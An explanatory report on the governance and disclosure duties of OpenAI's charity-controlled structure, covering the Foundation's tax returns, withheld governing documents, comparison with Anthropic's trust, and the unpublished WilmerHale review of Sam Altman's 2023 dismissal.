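# What AI companies controlled by non-profits must disclose about their governance, and who can enforce it

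## How a charity comes to control an AI company

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The charity is the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware non-profit called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells the technology, even though other shareholders own most of OpenAI Group. This arrangement is usually called non-profit control. Both bodies have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

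To judge whether a charity really directs a company, outsiders need to know what the charter and bylaws provide, how directors deal with conflicts of interest, what the board decided, what any investigation found, and where the money went. How much of this governance information a charity-controlled company must disclose, and who could make it disclose more, depends first on what a charity is.

### Charities and their beneficiaries

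In US law, a charity is an organisation that has a public purpose, such as education, science or the relief of poverty, and may not distribute its earnings to insiders. Most charities, including OpenAI's non-profit, are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. A charity that is a corporation has directors but typically no shareholders, so nobody can take over its board by buying stock. Instead of owners it has beneficiaries, the people its purpose serves. Its directors have a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on others' behalf) to advance that purpose.

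A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot vote out or sue its directors, as a company's shareholders can, because they are too many and too loosely defined, and courts seldom grant them standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. State law instead makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for holding the directors to account. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes attorney general Kathy Jennings as the legal representative of the beneficiaries of non-profits, and gives OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In law she therefore represents everyone, though only Delaware's voters elect her. California's attorney general has a similar role because OpenAI holds its charitable assets there.

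Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general from legal scholars, non-profit groups and former OpenAI employees, interprets the directors' duty strictly. It argues that OpenAI's non-profit must govern in humanity's interest even if the business never makes any money. It also argues that an act which clearly threatens the charitable purpose exceeds the corporation's legal powers, and so does not bind the charity even if directors with no personal stake approved it. The signatories were campaigning against a restructuring, so this is an advocate's reading of Delaware law. But the letter's basic point, that directors owe this duty to the public and an attorney general can enforce it, agrees with Delaware's own description of the attorney general's office.

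### From research lab to subsidiary

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. They feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, the leading AI lab, would develop AGI for the benefit of its shareholders. Their founding announcement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave $130.5 million, according to the open letter, and received no shares or votes in return.

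By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they could raise in donations. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but was controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors and employees could earn only a capped return, and everything above the cap belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake.

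Microsoft accepted these terms. It invested $1 billion at the start and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of non-profit accountability. OpenAI promised Microsoft a share of future profits up to 100 times its initial investment, but did not give it a seat on the non-profit's board.

The activities of OpenAI's charity shrank. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to public tax filings cited in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report published by WTOP. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. For most of this period, the charity mattered mainly because it chose the board, rather than for its grants.

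### November 2023

Altman, by then chief executive, testified to Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He listed non-profit control first among its safeguards, six months before the board used that control to remove him as chief executive.

On 17 November 2023 the directors removed Altman. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples, and they added little while staff and investors pressed for his return. He returned within a week. All but one of the directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts. A law firm later reviewed the episode, but OpenAI did not publish the firm's report.

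The crisis showed that the non-profit's legal power was real but fragile. A charity's board dismissed the head of a company in which Microsoft had invested billions, and it needed no investor's consent. But people with no vote on the board could undo the decision by threatening to take their labour and money elsewhere. The lack of explanation probably weakened the board's position further, though this can't be tested. No statute obliges a charity's directors to publish their reasons for dismissing an executive, so the public, on whose behalf the directors were acting, could not insist on hearing them.

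### The 2025 arrangement

The next change began in late 2024, when several investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted into a more conventional business with no cap on profits. OpenAI's first plan for the conversion would have ended the non-profit's control over the business. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and credited the decision to discussions with Jennings's and Bonta's offices and with civic leaders.

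The recapitalization that followed closed in October 2025 on terms the attorneys general had negotiated. It turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group and replaced the capped returns with ordinary stock, which has no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

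These holdings have made the charity rich on paper. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group comes from special voting rights that it alone holds. That control does not depend on the size of its 26% stake, which would not normally be enough to pick a board. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the open letter's campaigners say in Not for Private Gain's *November Update* that this right is not exclusive. If they are right, someone else could remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep, although the Foundation would still choose the successor.

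At closing, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and OpenAI had a year to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that most of the Foundation's directors are supervising themselves when the Foundation supervises OpenAI Group. To find out whether the charity ever overruled the company, an outsider would need records of what the directors decided in each role.

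### What a public benefit corporation owes

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, PBC directors can give up profit for the public's sake without having to justify it as good for stockholders in the end.

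A public benefit corporation's (PBC's) duty to balance interests is looser than a charity's duty to its purpose. The board decides how much weight each interest gets, as the article in Mint notes. Enforcement is also weaker. Not for Private Gain argues that the people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot enforce its directors' duties, and that only shareholders can sue over the balance, through a derivative suit (one that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf). Shareholders have much more reason to sue for more profit than for more public benefit.

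The letter made this objection to the abandoned plan, under which a PBC would have been independent of the charity. The objection has less force against the structure OpenAI adopted, because the Foundation is still a charity, an attorney general can hold its directors to their purpose, and those directors choose the PBC's board. The attorneys general also obtained a rule that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Still, charity law gives the public only indirect influence over the company. An attorney general has to act through the Foundation, and cannot do so without knowing what the Foundation's board did.

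### Who receives governance information, and why

It makes a large difference to whom a company discloses something. The audiences are the public, regulators, investors and courts:

- The public can read the Form 990, a yearly return that most US charities file with the tax authority and must show to anyone who asks. It can read whatever else a company chooses to post. It cannot ask follow-up questions and expect an answer.
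- Regulators can. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony before any lawsuit, in September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). What a regulator learns this way need not reach the public.
- Investors in a private company bargain for information in contracts that outsiders rarely see. Once a company offers shares to the public, securities law requires a prospectus that anyone can read, such as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
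- Courts can order a party to produce documents and witnesses, and evidence from a trial often becomes public. Somebody with standing has to sue first. California did so in November 2026 over OpenAI's testing of dangerous models, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

A duty to disclose can come from a statute, an agreement or a voluntary promise, and its source determines how easily a company can escape it. A statute requires the Foundation to file Form 990, and only a legislature can repeal that requirement. Delaware's right to advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's corporate governance comes from the commitments that Jennings secured in 2025. Usually only the parties to an agreement like this can enforce it, and they can also amend it, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken a term can do little except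 complain to the attorney general. OpenAI publishes the web page on its structure voluntarily and could take it down at any time. Laws against fraud and deceptive business practices restrict what a company can say on such a page, but they seldom require it to say anything.

OpenAI may have to disclose a fact to one audience but not to another. For example, an agreement requires OpenAI to notify Delaware's attorney general of a governance change, but the agreement itself does not entitle the public to a copy of that notice.

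### Anthropic's trust

Non-profit control is rare among AI companies, and OpenAI appears to be the only leading developer controlled by a charity. Its May 2025 announcement described the public benefit corporation (PBC) as the standard form at rival laboratories such as Anthropic. Anthropic is the closest comparison because it has also given an outside body power over its board.

That body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect a growing number of directors over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term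 Benefit Trust* (2023). By the time of Anthropic's stock listing in late 2026, that number had reached a majority of the board's authorised seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains from the prospectus that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and can only elect and remove directors who could.

The trust's board majority is also less secure than the Foundation's power to appoint every director. Shortly before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats. Four were the trust's to fill, but one of those was vacant, so its directors had three of the six votes, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The listing also gave Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The commentator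 thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The decisive difference for disclosure is that the trust is not a charity. It files no Form 990, and attorneys general lack the charity-law powers over it that they have over the OpenAI Foundation. Its stock carries no economic rights, so it has no fortune to account for. As of early October 2026, loops found, the agreement governing the trust was not public and the trust had no obligation to file anything about itself. Much of what outsiders then learned about its powers came from the prospectus Anthropic filed later that month because it wanted to sell shares. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the prospectus also disclosed that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it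 from some of the governance requirements that other listed companies must meet.

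## The tax return and the withdrawn promise of documents

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation files a public tax return, but the return does not include most of what people wanted to know after the November 2023 crisis. For years, OpenAI had also stated on its return that the public could see its governing documents, conflict-of-interest rules and financial statements. When a magazine asked for them a few weeks after the crisis, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed.

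### What anyone may demand

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, enforces the public's right to inspect charities' tax documents. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, a charity must let anyone who asks inspect its application for tax exemption, including the supporting documents and any letter the IRS sent about it. It must also show its annual return, Form 990, with all schedules and attachments, for three years from the due date or the filing date, whichever is later. It may withhold its donors' names and addresses unless it is a private foundation, a charity typically funded by one family or company.

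According to the IRS, a charity should provide copies at once to anyone who asks in person and within 30 days to anyone who writes. The IRS must also supply the same documents. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, collects returns and publishes the main figures, and its *Openai Inc* covers OpenAI's charity from 2016 to 2024. A charity therefore gains little by refusing to provide a return.

Refusing also carries little risk. For returns due in 2026, the IRS sets the penalty at $25 a day, up to $13,000 for each annual return, a maximum reached after 520 days of refusal. Withholding an exemption application carries the same daily penalty, with no maximum. According to Venable's *Public Disclosure Rules for Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2000), a law firm's guide, the individuals responsible for the refusal pay the daily penalty, and the organisation can owe another $5,000 for each document it wilfully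 withholds.

Only the IRS can impose the penalty, as Nonprofit Issues' *What is the fine for not making the Form 990 public?* points out. If a charity turns someone away, that person can write to the IRS, which then contacts the charity and arranges a time for inspection, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations General Issues*.

### What a charity may keep to itself

Federal law does not require a charity to show the public its current bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements. Part VI, line 19 of Form 990 requires the charity to state whether it made these documents available to the public during the tax year and, if so, how. The charity answers in free text on Schedule O, and "not available" is an acceptable answer.

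Outsiders can sometimes find the documents elsewhere. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Can volunteers see bylaws and charters?*, the state where a charity incorporated usually supplies its charter, and a state where the charity has registered to raise money may also have a copy. Bylaws become public if the charity sent them to the IRS with its exemption application.

For OpenAI, these routes mostly produce old documents. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI applied for tax exemption in September 2016, attaching its certificate of incorporation, and registered with the California attorney general's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017. Both filings predate the for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI created in 2019. A charity that later rewrites its bylaws must describe significant changes on Form 990, but it does not have to attach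 the new text.

### WIRED's request

In December 2023 the magazine WIRED asked OpenAI for the documents mentioned on its returns. The magazine reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had sent only a narrow financial statement and said its policy had changed. Elon Musk's first complaint against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), retells the episode and notes that OpenAI had offered in its tax filings since its founding to give the public these documents.

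Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the change was made in 2022 to align with industry standards, under which companies do not distribute internal documents. This reason is weak because, although technology companies usually keep such documents private, they are not charities and have not told the tax authority that anyone may read them. The reported explanation also does not identify any harm from releasing the bylaws or the conflict policy, such as the loss of a trade secret.

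If the policy did change in 2022, the board crisis did not cause the change. OpenAI does not seem to have announced the change. A return covering 2022 would normally be due in 2023. If OpenAI repeated the old statement in that return, it was offering documents it had already decided to withhold.

The refusal came just after Microsoft had obtained an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, and the complaint argues that the documents could have shown whether OpenAI changed its governance to accommodate Microsoft. Current bylaws would also have shown what vote was needed to remove a director or the chief executive, and the conflict policy would have shown what Altman had to tell the board about his outside investments.

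### Whether anyone could enforce the old statement

Probably nobody could have enforced OpenAI's promise to share the documents. A charity uses line 19 of the tax return to describe what it did in one tax year, and makes no commitment there about the next. It can stop sharing its bylaws without breaking any tax rule, as long as it reports the change.

The IRS might have had a case if OpenAI reported the old practice for a year when the practice had already ended, because the law also penalises incorrect information on a return. Any penalty would have been small. For an organisation with gross receipts under about $1 million, the U.S. Code's *Failure to file certain information returns, registration statements, etc* caps the penalty at $10,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or 5% of the year's gross receipts, whichever is lower. The charity reported revenue of $44,485 for 2022. If its gross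 receipts were about the same, it could have owed at most roughly $2,200.

A donor has a better argument than a reporter, because a donor can claim to have relied on a promise of openness when giving money. Musk made a version of this argument in his complaint, which lists the end of "basic information to the public" among OpenAI's broken promises. But he asked the court for an accounting of how OpenAI had used donations, and did not specifically ask for the bylaws or the conflict policy.

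State attorneys general didn't need the promise at all, since they can demand a charity's governing documents under their own powers.

In May 2026, more than two years after WIRED's attempt, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for some of the same documents. Its letter to Altman requested every conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI had applied to its directors and officers since 2015, including one that OpenAI had once offered to any member of the public. It also requested documents about an audit committee that the new board had reportedly created to review conflicts of interest, and about which OpenAI had disclosed no details. The letter gave OpenAI two weeks to respond, but it was not a subpoena, so OpenAI would have faced no immediate legal penalty for ignoring it.

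### What a reader can learn from the return

Form 990 contains some governance information that a private company would not have to publish. A charity must list its directors and officers and what each received from the charity. A separate column shows what they received from related organisations, which in OpenAI's case are mainly the companies the non-profit controls.

The 2024 return shows that the charity paid its directors nothing, but related organisations paid eight outside directors about $971,000 in total, more than the charity's entire revenue of $691,271. Bret Taylor, the chair, received $140,000. In 2023, three of the directors who voted to remove Altman (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) received nothing. The business therefore appears to pay the people who supervise it on the public's behalf, though directors' fees are normal in business and these are not large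 for a company of OpenAI's size.

The 2023 return also shows some effects of the crisis. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for a few days, earned $3,720. Notes beside 11 of the 13 names listed refer to Schedule O, and these are the 11 people whose positions changed during the year. A reader can work out who came and went, but Form 990 does not require a charity to explain why it dismissed a chief executive.

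Two other schedules might seem more promising:

- **Schedule L** covers loans, grants and business deals between a charity and its insiders, such as directors, officers, their relatives and companies they own. ProPublica flags transactions of this kind for OpenAI only in 2016 and 2017. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the schedule generally covers the charity's own dealings, and after 2019 the for-profit arm did most of the business. A purchase by the for-profit arm from a company in which Altman had invested would not normally appear there.
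- **Schedule R** is a list of related organisations, with the charity's share in each and certain payments between them. It helps a reader trace the chain of companies between the charity and the business, which by 2023 was long enough that Musk's lawyers described parts of it only "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for facts they have not been able to confirm. Schedule R does not include the contracts that determine who controls what, or full accounts for each company.

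The financial figures can mislead a reader who does not know what the charity controls. In 2024 the charity spent $7.8 million, about $7.6 million of it on grants, and ended the year with total assets of $14.7 million. Less than a year later, Taylor valued its stake in the business at $130 billion, nearly 9,000 times those assets. The recapitalization changed the terms of the stake, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Still, the charity evidently recorded its interest in the business at little or no value on its 2024 balance sheet.

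### The word "safely"

A charity also states its mission on Form 990. On the 2023 return, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. The 2024 return uses the present wording, which omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, a scholar of non-profit accountability calls the deletion of "safely" a significant shift that had gone largely unreported outside specialist outlets.

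The mission line has little legal force of its own. A charity's board can reword its mission statement without anyone else's consent and report the new version on the next return. The directors are legally bound by the purpose clause in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI can change only by amending the certificate and filing the amendment in Delaware.

The original purpose clause, in the 2015 certificate that Musk attached to *Musk v. Altman*, does not include the word "safely" either. It states that the charity's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It adds that the technology will benefit the public and that the corporation will seek to open source it "when applicable". The certificate also irrevocably dedicates the charity's property to these purposes.

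OpenAI later amended the clause to remove the open-source commitment. The petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argues that this illegally diverted charitable assets under California law, because money that donors gave under the old purpose, and anything OpenAI developed with it, had to be used for that purpose. A similar argument would be much harder to make about "safely", since that word came from a mission statement and not from the clause under which the first donors gave.

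An officer signs Form 990 under penalty of perjury, so an attorney general who accused the directors of neglecting safety could still cite the old wording in the 2023 return as evidence of how they themselves described the mission. OpenAI could explain the change innocently, because its charter has stated the mission without "safely" since 2018 and the new wording may only make the return match it. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general are a far stronger source of safety obligations than the tax return.

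### When California requires audited accounts

State law can make one of the voluntary documents compulsory. Under California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, a charity registered in the state must have its accounts independently audited for any year in which its gross revenue, excluding certain government grants and contracts, reaches $2 million. It must make the audited statements available to the public within nine months of the year's end, in the same way as its Form 990.

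Applying this threshold to the revenue figures on ProPublica gives an odd pattern:

| Year | Charity's revenue | Of which contributions | Reaches $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3,481,784 | $2,661,461 | Yes |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $3,066 | No |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1,611 | No |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | $5,023,159 | Yes |
| 2024 | $691,271 | $4,433 | No |

In 2024 the charity took in about 35% of the amount that triggers an audit, nearly all of it investment income. CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI, the business the charity controlled, expected revenue of about $3.7 billion that year, more than 5,000 times what the charity received. On a plain reading of the Act, only the charity's own revenue counts, so the duty to publish audited accounts came and went with donations while the business grew. The threshold spares small charities the cost of an audit, and it also exempted OpenAI's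 charity in 2024.

When WIRED made its request in December 2023, the last complete year was 2022. The charity fell far short of $2 million that year, so WIRED had no right under the Act to its audited accounts. Someone who asked for the 2023 accounts from October 2024 onward would apparently have had a right to them. Those accounts might have been useful, because accounting rules generally require a non-profit to include a business it controls in its financial statements, whereas Form 990 doesn't give consolidated figures.

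### The 2025 return and the Foundation's tax status

The 2025 return is the first to include the recapitalization and the Foundation's $140.2 billion in equity. The Foundation would pass the $2 million threshold by selling a very small part of its shares at a profit, so it will probably have to publish audited accounts in most years.

The OpenAI Foundation's size also makes its tax status more important. Despite its new name, it is not necessarily a private foundation in tax law. For 2016 to 2024 it reported as a public charity, filing Form 990 rather than the Form 990-PF that private foundations file. If it became a private foundation, it would have to disclose its donors' names and would come under a federal rule that generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Because the Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI Group, it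 might have to sell shares to comply.

A charity that depends on donations usually remains a public charity by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support. OpenAI's charity had total support of about $9.4 million from 2020 to 2024, and more than half of it, about $5 million, was contributed in 2023. If a single private donor gave all of that $5 million, only about $188,000 of it would count, and the public share would be at most about 30%. The charity would then have had to rely on a looser test, which requires a public share of at least 10% and considers other circumstances. If the money came from many donors, or from another public charity, it could easily have passed the one-third test.

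The charity calculates this percentage on Schedule A, which the public may inspect. Schedule B lists the donors' names, but a public charity may remove them from the copy it gives the public.

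## The unpublished investigation of the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's tax return for 2023 shows which directors left that year, but not why they had dismissed Sam Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The review took three months, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a roughly 400-word summary of the findings. Later reporting suggests that the lawyers gave the board everything else orally, so there may never have been a full written report to publish.

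### Who ordered the review

In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, a 2026 interview with The Verge, the journalist Ronan Farrow said the directors who had fired Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of giving up their seats. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff in November 2023 that the new board would oversee an independent review. On 8 December Taylor added that he and his fellow director Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had formed a committee, interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

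Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the firing, which counts in favour of their independence. But both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI had agreed on 21 November to rehire him, before the review began. If they had concluded he should go, they would have reopened a crisis in which, by Techzine's count, more than 700 employees had campaigned for his return.

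According to OpenAI, WilmerHale was to review the events around Altman's dismissal and his and Greg Brockman's removal from the board. OpenAI said the firm also evaluated management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board or that it found itself. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi draws on a New Yorker investigation that Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026 to describe a narrower inquiry, which concentrated on whether Altman had committed specific crimes and largely ignored his earlier conduct. thezvi is a harsh critic of OpenAI, and WilmerHale's engagement letter, which might settle the point, is not public.

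### What the summary resolved

OpenAI announced the outcome of the investigation on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed Altman's firing to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between him and the old board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

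WilmerHale criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without warning the main stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

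The finding is narrower than an acquittal, though some of the press treated it as one, as the headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) shows. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason, but only very serious conduct would oblige it to do so. Boards could differ on whether to fire an executive for the wide range of behaviour in between, including repeated dishonesty. According to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023*, a person close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that the review had certainly not found Altman to be a model of honesty.

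OpenAI also did not disclose whether WilmerHale thought the old board's central accusation was true. The board had said publicly that Altman was not consistently candid with it, and WilmerHale concluded that this statement accurately recounted the directors' reasons for firing him.

OpenAI left out of its announcement:

- the firm's instructions and a list of the issues it examined;
- what Altman had allegedly told or concealed from directors, and whether the firm believed the allegations;
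- the names of the people interviewed, and whether anyone had refused to cooperate;
- the documents, such as the roughly 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel records that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had compiled for other directors;
- the text of the board's resolutions and the committee's reasons for recommending that Altman stay.

### Helen Toner's account

In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, described some of the missing allegations on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to Toner, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she published a research paper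 he disliked. She said two executives had also given the board screenshots and other evidence of his behaviour.

Taylor replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the WilmerHale review. He and Summers also answered an article in The Economist by Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

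Toner's account does not clearly contradict the summary. WilmerHale ruled out statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause of the firing, but Toner complained about statements to the board. Even her point about safety processes fits, because directors could have fired Altman for misinforming them about safety without worrying about any particular product. Alternatively, WilmerHale may have investigated her examples and found them exaggerated. She was defending her own decision, and the firm had heard many other witnesses.

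Readers can't tell from the summary which of these explanations is correct. Taylor and Summers knew what the firm had found about Toner's examples, and they used the review to answer her without disclosing those findings.

### Whether a written report exists

OpenAI's announcement mentions findings but not a report, and states that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". Several outlets assumed in 2024 that the firm had written a report. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one that day, and Bloomberg Law also referred to one.

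The New Yorker's investigation fits OpenAI's wording better. According to Mint's account of the article, the inquiry's findings were limited to oral briefings. Techzine adds that six people involved in the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit transparency. Both outlets write that no written report was published or released, but one could exist that OpenAI kept private.

Most likely, no full report exists. The papers that the court reviewed before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit also weakly support this. His motion to exclude evidence about the review had five exhibits, including draft board resolutions and OpenAI's press release, and none was a report by WilmerHale. But OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged. The lawyers must also have made some written record, such as interview notes, because 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews are too much to remember.

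Lawyers often advise clients to receive sensitive findings orally, because opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand a document that does not exist. This can also leave a company's own directors uninformed. Delaware law lets directors inspect corporate records for purposes related to their role, but that right is of little use if the findings were never written down. OpenAI elected three new directors on the day it announced the review's outcome. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings, and a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage that thezvi quotes. If that person is right, some of the directors responsible for supervising Altman knew little more about the review than the public did. Some board members told the New Yorker that doubts about the review's integrity could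 require another investigation.

### Privilege and how a client loses it

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client from disclosure unless the client waives it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a corporation's lawyers so that the lawyers can advise the corporation. A review like WilmerHale's normally qualifies if legal advice was one of its main purposes. Work-product protection, a related doctrine, covers notes and analysis that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation.

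Neither protects the underlying facts. If Altman misled a director at a meeting, somebody suing OpenAI can question both of them about the meeting, even if they have described it to WilmerHale. Existing company records don't become privileged when a lawyer reads them either. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a federal magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing because they were relevant to Musk's claims. A company can usually still withhold its lawyers' advice under such an order.

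The privilege belongs to the client, so OpenAI's board could have waived it and published everything. But a client who discloses part of a privileged investigation may lose protection for the rest, because courts do not want one side to reveal the helpful parts and hide the others. Courts have not settled how far a public summary waives the privilege. One case involved a book in which the lawyer Alan Dershowitz described conversations with his client Claus von Bülow. In 1987 the federal appeals court in New York held that von Bülow had given up protection only for what the book revealed, since he had not used the conversations in court.

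Baylor, a private university in Texas that is also a charity, fared worse. In 2016 it published 13 pages of findings and 105 recommendations from a law firm's review of how it had handled reports of sexual assault. That firm, too, had reported orally. When former students sued, a federal judge ruled in 2017 that Baylor had waived attorney-client privilege over the investigation, although work-product protection still covered much of the lawyers' own material. A federal rule of evidence adopted in 2008 limits waiver only when a client discloses something in a federal case or to a federal agency, so it does not cover a press release.

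OpenAI had already accepted some of this risk by publishing a summary. Musk objected before trial that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred OpenAI's witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. In practice, OpenAI could not tell the jury, as it could tell reporters, that an independent review supported Altman. The judge's stated concern was that such testimony would require a "mini-trial" about the investigation, and she did not rule that OpenAI had waived privilege.

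### The absence of a duty to publish

No statute required OpenAI to publish the findings, just as none had required the old board to explain the dismissal. Delaware corporate law lets directors decide what to publish about an internal investigation. Form 990 requires charities to report one kind of governance failure, a significant diversion of assets, but nobody had alleged that here. Even a listed company, which must announce a chief executive's departure within four business days, does not generally have to give the reason.

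An attorney general could have demanded information about the crisis from OpenAI, but the privilege would have applied against that demand too.

### Reasons for saying little

OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for publishing only a summary. The closest thing to a reason is in Taylor's November 2023 message to staff, where he listed the review among the steps that would "further stabilize the OpenAI organization". The other arguments below are ones lawyers make for boards in general, and OpenAI's directors may or may not have had them in mind.

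Litigation is probably the most persuasive reason for not publishing the findings. Musk had sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the announcement, and the Wall Street Journal had just reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. A detailed account of Altman's statements to the board could have helped both Musk's case and the SEC's inquiry. But lawsuits end, so this reason justifies a delay better than it justifies permanent silence. A board can also ask its lawyers from the start for two documents, a factual account for publication and separate legal advice. Publishing the account would still risk waiving legal privilege, but the boundary between public and privileged material would be easier to defend.

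Boards also argue that witnesses speak more freely if they expect confidentiality. Some do, particularly employees describing a chief executive who still runs the company. But lawyers who interview employees normally warn them that the privilege belongs to the company, which can disclose what they said, so a witness who understands the warning can't count on confidentiality. A published account can leave out names and identifying details, although this protects sources less well in a small group of executives. That risk is a good reason to withhold interview notes, but a weaker reason to withhold the investigation's conclusions.

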